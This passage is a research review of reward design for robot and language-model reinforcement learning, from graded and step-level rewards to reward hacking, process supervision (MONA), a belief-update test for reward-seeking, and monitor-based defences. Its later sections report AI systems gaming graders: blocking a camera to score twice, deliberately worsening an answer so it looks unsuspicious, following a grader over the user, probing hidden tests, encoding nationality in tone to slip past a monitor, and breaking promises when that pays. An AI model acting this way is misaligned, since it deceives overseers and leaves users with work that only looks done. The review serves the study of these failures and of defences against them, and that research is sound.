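These results are compatible. A yes-or-no reward works well if it is accurate, as the simulator's signal was in Robomimic. A small model trained only on yes-or-no labels may not be accurate enough, but a strong model that is given an image of success for comparison may be. A policy trained from scratch also needs other guidance before a yes-or-no reward can help, and VLMeg's exploration reward provides it. The MetaWorld results therefore don't show that a yes-or-no reward alone is better than a progress model.

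The same differences may explain why RoboReward did well in one set of real-world experiments and badly in another. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it greatly improved a pretrained policy at opening a drawer and moving a toy. Liu and colleagues used it with a different learning method, in which people could step in to help a Franka arm close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube. In those tests, RoboReward confused near-successes with successes, people had to keep intervening, and the success rate did not rise reliably. With VLMeg, the success rate rose and people intervened less often. VLMeg also had three expert videos of each task, which gave its judge much more information about what success should look like.

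### Giving failures different scores

A yes-or-no reward gives an attempt that leaves the mug on the rim of the sink the same score as one that never moves it. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps one reward per attempt but grades the failures. A pretrained video model converts each attempt into a vector, and a failure gets a higher reward the closer its vector is to those of successful attempts in the same batch. A success always gets 1. The method requires no demonstrations or definitions of the task's stages, but each batch must include a success for comparison.

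Graded rewards change which attempts GRPO reinforces. Suppose a group of eight has one success, three near-misses that score 0.6 and four clear failures that score 0.1. The success gets an advantage of 1.85, the near-misses 0.62 and the clear failures −0.93. With a yes-or-no reward, all seven failures would get −0.38. The graded reward therefore makes the near-misses more likely, which helps if they are a step towards success but hurts if they are a dead end.

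Fei and colleagues used a graded reward to train a policy that started with one demonstration per task and a 48.9% success rate on LIBERO, the same starting point that Li and colleagues used for yes-or-no rewards. Success rose to 99.2% with the graded reward, compared with 96.9% for Li and colleagues. The gap was widest on the long tasks, at 98.6% against 91.7%. The graded reward also led to faster learning than ordinary GRPO in a direct comparison, especially on the long tasks.

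The benefit depended on how well the system measured similarity. The policy learned very slowly when the system compared pixels. With ImageBind, a general model for comparing images and other data, the success rate levelled off at about 85%. Fei and colleagues chose not to score individual steps because they worried that detailed rewards would lead the policy to a poor solution.

Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, published in September 2026, do give different parts of an attempt different rewards. They build a simulated copy of the robot's workspace and divide each task into phases by hand. The simulator knows the position of every object, so it can tell which phase the robot reached and how far it got. If an attempt fails, the labels work as follows:

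1. The credit c is the highest progress that the attempt reached, from 0 to 1.
2. Every step in a completed phase gets a reward of c.
3. Every step in the phase where the attempt failed gets 0.
4. Training converts each reward r into a label 2r − 1, so rewards above 0.5 encourage an action and rewards below 0.5 discourage it.

Successful attempts get close to 1, with a small deduction for being slow. Suppose the mug task has three equal phases: grasping, carrying and placing. If the robot fails halfway through placing, c is 0.83, so the label is +0.67 for grasping and carrying and −1 for placing. If it drops the mug halfway through carrying, c is 0.5 and the grasp gets a label of 0. If it drops the mug earlier in the carrying phase, the grasp gets a slightly negative label even though it was good.

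Chen and colleagues compared these labels with a yes-or-no reward in simulation, using the same learning method for both. On all three tasks, the phase labels led to faster learning and higher final success, while training on the yes-or-no reward did not settle reliably. The small deduction for slow successes doesn't seem to explain this. A reward that had the deduction but no phases did worse on a real robot under new lighting and backgrounds:

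| Reward | Pick and place | Sweep | Plug in a connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, less a deduction for time | 60.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Distance to the goal | 66.7% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Phase labels | 80.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

They also checked whether the labels identified the right phase. For 192 failed attempts, they reset the simulator to earlier points to find where the policy could no longer recover. The phase labels agreed with this test in 78.1% of cases. Labels based on distance to the goal agreed in 46.4%, which is worse than always choosing the most common phase (52.1%).

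The advantage over other full training systems was smaller. Under the new conditions, the better of two policies trained with phase labels succeeded in 72.2% of 90 real trials. When the same policy was trained with only yes-or-no rewards using PPO, a standard method that also learns a value function, it succeeded in 67.8%. That difference could easily be due to chance. A learned value function may recover much of what the phase labels provide.

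### Convincing near-misses

Progress models learn mostly from successful attempts, in which a scene that looks like a late stage of the task is close to success. Failed attempts can produce similar scenes even when the task is not close to done. In the empty grasp, for example, the arm ends up exactly where it would be after a delivery.

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this error with one successful and one failed attempt at folding clothes. For each of several progress models, they gave a reward of 1 whenever estimated progress reached a new high, then compared the two attempts' total rewards. The failed attempt earned 88% as much as the successful one with Robometer, 84% with Robo-Dopamine, and 97% with GVL, which asks a general vision-language model to estimate progress.

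Their own model, RARM, withholds the reward when it is unsure. It needs one successful demonstration of the task and works in four steps:

1. It divides the demonstration into short clips, each with a progress value from 0 to 1 according to its position.
2. During an attempt, it compares the last five frames with every clip and finds the best match.
3. If the match is weaker than a threshold for that clip, the progress estimate stays where it was.
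4. If the match is strong enough and its progress value is a new high, the robot gets a reward of 1.

The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with RARM, but almost twice as much without the confidence threshold. This is only one pair of attempts, but training results are consistent with it. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained policy on a real two-armed robot with three different rewards. The table shows successes in 30 trials after 90 training attempts.

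| Task | Before training | Yes-or-no reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The handover results show that an unreliable progress model can be worse than none. A better model helped most in folding clothes, where complete successes were so rare that the yes-or-no reward gave the policy little to learn from. Even RARM was slow to help there, raising the number of successes only from 2 to 4 after 30 training attempts.

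RARM never subtracts progress it has already credited. The robot that knocked the mug out of the sink would keep all the credit it had earned for putting it in. In the simulated experiments, Yang and colleagues combined every progress reward with a signal for task success, which helps correct such cases. RARM also has trouble with repetitive tasks, because similar scenes can occur at different stages, and with contact details that a camera cannot show.

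Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, judge the movement instead of the scene. From the instruction and recent images, a model trained only on successful demonstrations predicts how the scene should change next. It expresses this change as an arrow in the space of image features. The system then compares the predicted arrow with the actual one. If θ is the angle between them and m is the length of the shorter arrow divided by the length of the longer, the reward is

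r = m · cos θ − 0.3 · (1 − m)

with a minimum of −1.

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right direction, right amount | 1 |
| Right direction, half or twice the amount | 0.35 |
| Unrelated direction, right amount | 0 |
| No movement | −0.3 |
| Opposite direction, right amount | −1 |

When the arm catches the mug and flips it out, the whole scene still looks like the end of the task, so a progress score might stay high. But the change in the scene is wrong, so this reward should fall at that moment. If the robot then recovers, the reward can rise again. Zhang and colleagues report that the method separated successes from failures better than progress models did and reduced reward hacking.

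Robo-Dopamine also has an optional safeguard. In unfamiliar situations, its progress estimates from the first frame and from the goal image tend to differ. The more they differ, the less the system changes its overall progress estimate.

### Costs, errors and freedom

Process rewards don't always require more labels than outcome rewards. For a new task, the methods need the following:

| Method | What someone has to supply |
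|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reward from a person | A label for every attempt |
| VLMeg | Three to five expert videos and access to a strong model |
| Robo-Dopamine, RARM | One demonstration |
| Success Visitation Matching | An outcome label for every attempt |
| Phase labels | A simulated copy of the workspace and hand-written phases |

Fan and colleagues found in September 2026 that a judge trained only on final verdicts partly learns to locate errors, so it could provide some step labels without extra work. The judge located errors much less well in agent tasks than in math, so its labels there are probably too unreliable to be the only reward for each step.

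Step rewards create many more opportunities for error, but the damage an error does depends on how the reward is calculated. With potential-based shaping, overestimating progress in a single frame adds to the reward for the step before and subtracts the same amount, after discounting, from the step after, so the discounted total for the attempt is unchanged. The error makes learning noisier but doesn't favour the wrong behaviour. If the robot is instead rewarded whenever estimated progress reaches a new high, one overestimated frame can earn a reward that it keeps. Nothing cancels a wrong final verdict either, and it affects every step of the attempt.

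In most of the experiments, step rewards or graded scores sped up learning, but their effect on the final success rate varied. The effect was small on Robo-Dopamine's simulated tasks, where training on outcomes alone also reached about 80%, and large for folding clothes and for the two real tasks on which outcome rewards produced no learning. Step rewards seem to help most when the policy rarely succeeds and the task has a recognisable order of stages.

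An outcome reward leaves the robot free to find its own method, such as the can-pushing that Li and colleagues observed. RARM might give no reward for the push if it doesn't match the demonstration, and Dream2Reward might penalise it. Potential-based shaping wouldn't change how good an option pushing is, but the robot could still take longer to discover it. Fei and colleagues found that their trained policy moved through a wider region than one that only imitated demonstrations. They didn't make the same comparison with a policy trained on yes-or-no rewards, so grading failed attempts may still have narrowed the search.

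Success Visitation Matching reduces this conflict because a new way of doing the task joins the set of successes the first time it works. The method is a sensible first choice for a robot that sometimes succeeds, since it needs only outcome labels. But before the first success, it gives every action the same minimum reward, so the robot needs demonstrations, a pretrained policy or an exploration reward to get started.

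## When an agent satisfies the judge without doing the task

Training pushes a policy towards whatever earns reward, whether the reward comes at every step or only at the end. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The term covers three problems: the judge can be wrong about the result, the agent can reach a real result by unacceptable means, or the agent can come to pursue the judge's approval for its own sake.

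### The result, the means and the aim

The empty grasp misleads a judge by accident, but an agent can also learn to change the evidence. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small grid game in which the agent should push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first puts a block in front of the camera, it can push both blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice.

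The broken plate is a mild case of an agent getting a real result by unacceptable means. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a more deliberate case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a solution it had made worse on purpose, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A judge that saw only the solution would have had no reason to reject it.

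METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, rates such incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user allowed and one for how much it did to hide this. The broken plate would score zero on both because the arm hit it by accident.

Højmark and colleagues also give an example of what they call reward-seeking, in which an agent pursues approval itself. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader (the automated process that scores answers) rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user and followed the grader. A reward-seeking agent does the task properly as long as the judge rewards exactly that, so tests with an accurate judge won't reveal the reward-seeking. METR investigated a July 2026 hacking incident and found that agents under test had gone to great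 lengths to learn how they were scored (summarised by Greenblatt, 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### The argument for supervising the process

Some researchers conclude that people should judge an AI system's steps and leave its results out of training. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in 2022, is the best-known statement of this view. (Ought is the organisation that built Elicit, an AI research assistant.) The safety argument has five premises:

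1. Nobody can fully specify what they want from a long task. No instrument measures "side effects we wouldn't like if we understood them", so training has to use a proxy, and the proxy can't fully separate results that seem good from results that are good.
2. As AI systems improve, more and more optimization goes into raising the proxy. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is easier than doing the work, this will eventually happen.
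3. People can trust work without having seen results from similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.
4. People can divide long tasks into short steps that make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, one can clarify the question, search for studies, discard the unsuitable ones and summarise the rest. People can demonstrate each step and give feedback on it.
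5. If every component does a job that people understand, and was built because of arguments that it would do that job well, there is no outcome measure for the system to game.

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that supervising the steps may be the only option for tasks such as a thirty-year forecast or a question of government policy, because outcome labels are very hard to get or don't exist. They also argue for starting early, because outcome-based training is hard to abandon once an industry depends on it.

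### Replies to the premises

Judging steps also relies on a proxy, because whoever approves a step is estimating whether it will help, and an agent can learn to make its steps look helpful. For example, a robot rewarded for estimated progress can learn to linger just short of completion. Outcomes also vary greatly in how hard they are to specify, with "the mug is in the sink" taking far less work than "this policy will do more good than harm over thirty years". One reader of Ought's essay suggested using the limited supply of human supervision to define outcomes better. The reader thought a system optimized for a known outcome in a known environment may be easier to predict than an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines.

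The prediction that training will push an agent to tamper with the measurement assumes that tampering stays easier than doing the task. A better judge can make tampering harder than the task, and an agent can't learn a hack it never tries. But more capable agents try more things, so they are more likely to find a hack.

People rarely trust a piece of work only because they understand the steps. Programmers reason about their code, but they also run it. Checking the real effects can catch a failure that plausible steps hide. When a robot closes its gripper without catching the mug, every step from the reach to the release can look correct, but a clear picture of the counter shows that the mug never moved.

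Some good solutions include steps that people wouldn't approve. When the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, top players thought it was a blunder, and they saw that it was brilliant only after the game. A judge that scored each move would probably have penalised it. Such a judge could also rule out smaller discoveries, like that of the robot that learned to push a can into place instead of lifting it. Another reader of the essay worried that fixed procedures would limit a model's creativity in this way.

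The last premise requires the components to keep their separate jobs. Their owners can nearly always improve some overall measure by training them together, but then no component makes sense alone. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure to do this, and concede that end-to-end training has already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. A reader doubted that companies would resist the pressure for safety, but thought modular systems might win because many products can share the cost of training one module.

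The argument is therefore strongest for tasks whose results nobody can check in time, and much weaker for tasks with an easy final check that the agent can't influence.

### Optimizing one approved step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea of process supervision into a training method, MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize the current reward plus all later ones:

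r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval of the current action:

r_t + approval_t

The overseer's approval forecasts how useful an action will be, without seeing what the action led to. If the task has only an outcome reward, r_t is zero until the last step, so the approval is the only guidance before then.

In the grid game, each block in the hole earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. Suppose that blocking the camera takes 20 extra steps. The hack then loses 0.2 points and gains 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours it. MONA does not credit the second block's point to the earlier steps that blocked the camera. The agent gains from those steps only if the overseer approves of them. In the experiment, the approval came from a policy that did the task as intended, and the agent trained with MONA did not learn the hack.

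The two other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on tasks with two steps. In the programming task, the agent first wrote ten tests and then a program, and the program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which a trivial program could pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate tests that it had never seen. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower reward and wrote better programs. Ten runs of each method showed this pattern. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn, which may have affected how it explored.)

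In the loan task, the agent got good results by forbidden means. It first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

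With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's decisions were more accurate than cash flow alone could explain, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. The agent had learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. With MONA, the agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

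The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages, but not that the monitor's penalty caused them. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hinted at it instead of stating it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality.

MONA's protection depends on approving steps without using their outcomes. When a fixed copy of the model decided on the rewritten application and the approval was based on a score of that decision, the hints about nationality came back. This rules out using many of the step rewards in the previous section as the approval. For example, Success Visitation Matching rewards steps that are common in successful attempts. If the judge counts attempts that block the camera as successful, the method will reward blocking the camera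 too.

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained on the whole attempt, and it would have great difficulty learning something like Move 37. MONA also doesn't stop a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The size of a step therefore matters. Approving each of a robot's 50 commands per second would be pointless, but if the whole mug task were one step, MONA would provide no protection.

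Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent optimizes over the next few steps and relies on approval after that. In the grid game, looking further ahead made up for unreliable approval, but looking too far ahead brought the hack back.

The January 2025 MONA paper advised against using the method on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. It recommended MONA for cases in which even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody fully trusts the monitor. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacks have since caused some real-world incidents, which makes those cases less hypothetical.

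### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell a reward-seeking model from a helpful one, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader, meaning what the models treated as true when they acted. They did this in four steps:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and research papers, from a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code. It writes a similar set in which users prefer the opposite style. The documents describe these preferences, but not how AI models respond to them.
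2. One copy of the model under test trains on both sets.
3. A second copy trains on documents in which the grader and the users have swapped preferences.
4. Both copies write code, with no reminder of the documents.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

gap = (how often the style appears when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (how often it appears when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

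A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents need to describe a conflict between the two because, if they described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might treat it as the users' preference too.

The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because its training had not fully overcome the original model's tendencies.

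They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from an o3 reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The preferences concerned matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When neither party was the grader, the gap between them changed much less. The trend was clear on short programming problems and on a test about keeping promises, but mixed on two of the other main tests.

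The promise test also measured honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. This time, the documents described a conflict between completing tasks and being honest. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
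|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. Results were similar in a test where it could falsify a report.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice was 33 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to hack its rewards. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

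All four checkpoints came from a single run, so something other than the reward could have changed during training. Højmark and colleagues considered several alternatives, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found that none adequately explained the trend. The trend may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reports trying to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and finding no such effect. The replication was a project for a training course, and o3's training may have differed in ways that matter, but the finding suggests that training on outcomes doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

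### Which traits training selects

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a general framework for studying such changes, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be any recognisable feature of a model's behaviour, such as checking its work or reasoning about the grader.

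Success conditioning is a simple example of this kind of pressure, because it spreads any trait that is more common among successful attempts, even if the trait did not cause the success.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose, for example, that each round of training on one task raises the odds of using a trick specific to that task by 20%, while each round on any task raises the odds of working out what the grader rewards by 10%.

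| 40 rounds of training | Odds of the task-specific trick | Odds of working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|
| All on one task | × 1,470 | × 45 |
| Four on each of ten tasks | × 2 | × 45 |

The trick spreads much faster when there is only one task. With ten tasks, each trick gets only four of the forty rounds, while the general strategy benefits from all of them. This also applies to desirable general strategies, such as reading the instructions carefully. Varied training makes general strategies more valuable, but it favours reward-seeking over honest work only if reward-seeking also scores better.

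*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a separate mathematical toy model. In that model, if training is varied enough, reward-seeking can dominate by the end even if it was very rare at the start.

The o3 results don't test this prediction, because they compare early and late checkpoints of one run rather than narrow and varied training. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of compute, some on a few environments and some on many, and measure the gap in each. Højmark and colleagues also forecast that reward-seeking will grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

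### Partial defences

Hidden checks work if the agent can't see or influence them. In the programming experiment, the unseen tests immediately showed that the agent's high reward was undeserved. But agents look for such checks. Højmark and colleagues report that some o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of runs on tests designed to elicit reward-seeking. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Keeping the checks on a separate machine and returning no detailed results would make this harder.

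If hidden checks are expensive, a developer can apply them to a share a of the attempts and subtract a penalty P for each hack found. Suppose the ordinary judge always passes the hack, the hidden check always catches it, and honest work succeeds with probability p. Honest work then earns more on average if

P > (1 − a − p) / a

With checks on 10% of attempts, the penalty for cheating must be more than 4 to deter an agent that succeeds half the time. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, it must be more than 8.5, because that agent has less to lose by cheating. No penalty discourages a hack that the check can't detect.

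That gap is the main weakness of penalties for side effects, which require a detector. A penalty based on the GPT-4o mini judge described earlier would mostly punish innocent attempts. Penalties can still backfire when the detector is more accurate. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) tested monitors that made systematic errors. Neither discarding nor penalising flagged attempts stopped models from learning to hack, and in some environments penalties led to hacks that the monitor missed.

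The proposed alternative, GRAFT, keeps the flagged attempts but restricts what the model learns from them to an added set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. This reduced or stopped the hacking, and Hu and colleagues report that it also prevented hacks that the monitors couldn't detect. Detected and undetected hacks may be similar enough for the added parameters to absorb both. Because the monitor's verdict never enters the reward, the model has no incentive to hide from the monitor. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and simple monitors, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a leading model.

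Hu and colleagues also warn that a monitor can be useful early in training but miss hacks later, as the policy learns what the monitor fails to catch. Refreshing the judge with newly labelled attempts from the current policy should restore some of its accuracy. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem, and people can label only the hacks they recognise. If the model is reward-seeking, retraining may only teach it what the new judge rewards. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A developer can keep one judge out of training and watch for when its verdicts begin to diverge from those of the training judge.

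Scoring outcome and execution separately, as Rosset and colleagues do, makes it harder for a good result to hide bad conduct. If training adds the two scores together, however, the agent can make up for a violation with a better result. Requiring a minimum execution score before the outcome counts prevents this, but it also gives the agent a reason to hide violations.

In the loan experiment, the agent's decisions were accurate and the monitor found almost no mention of nationality, so both scores looked good. The researchers exposed the agent by changing only the applicant's nationality and seeing whether the decision changed. The ManipScope test similarly replayed one scene with different target objects. This kind of test works without a judge that can recognise the hack, but someone has to guess which fact the agent is misusing, and each guess requires another attempt.
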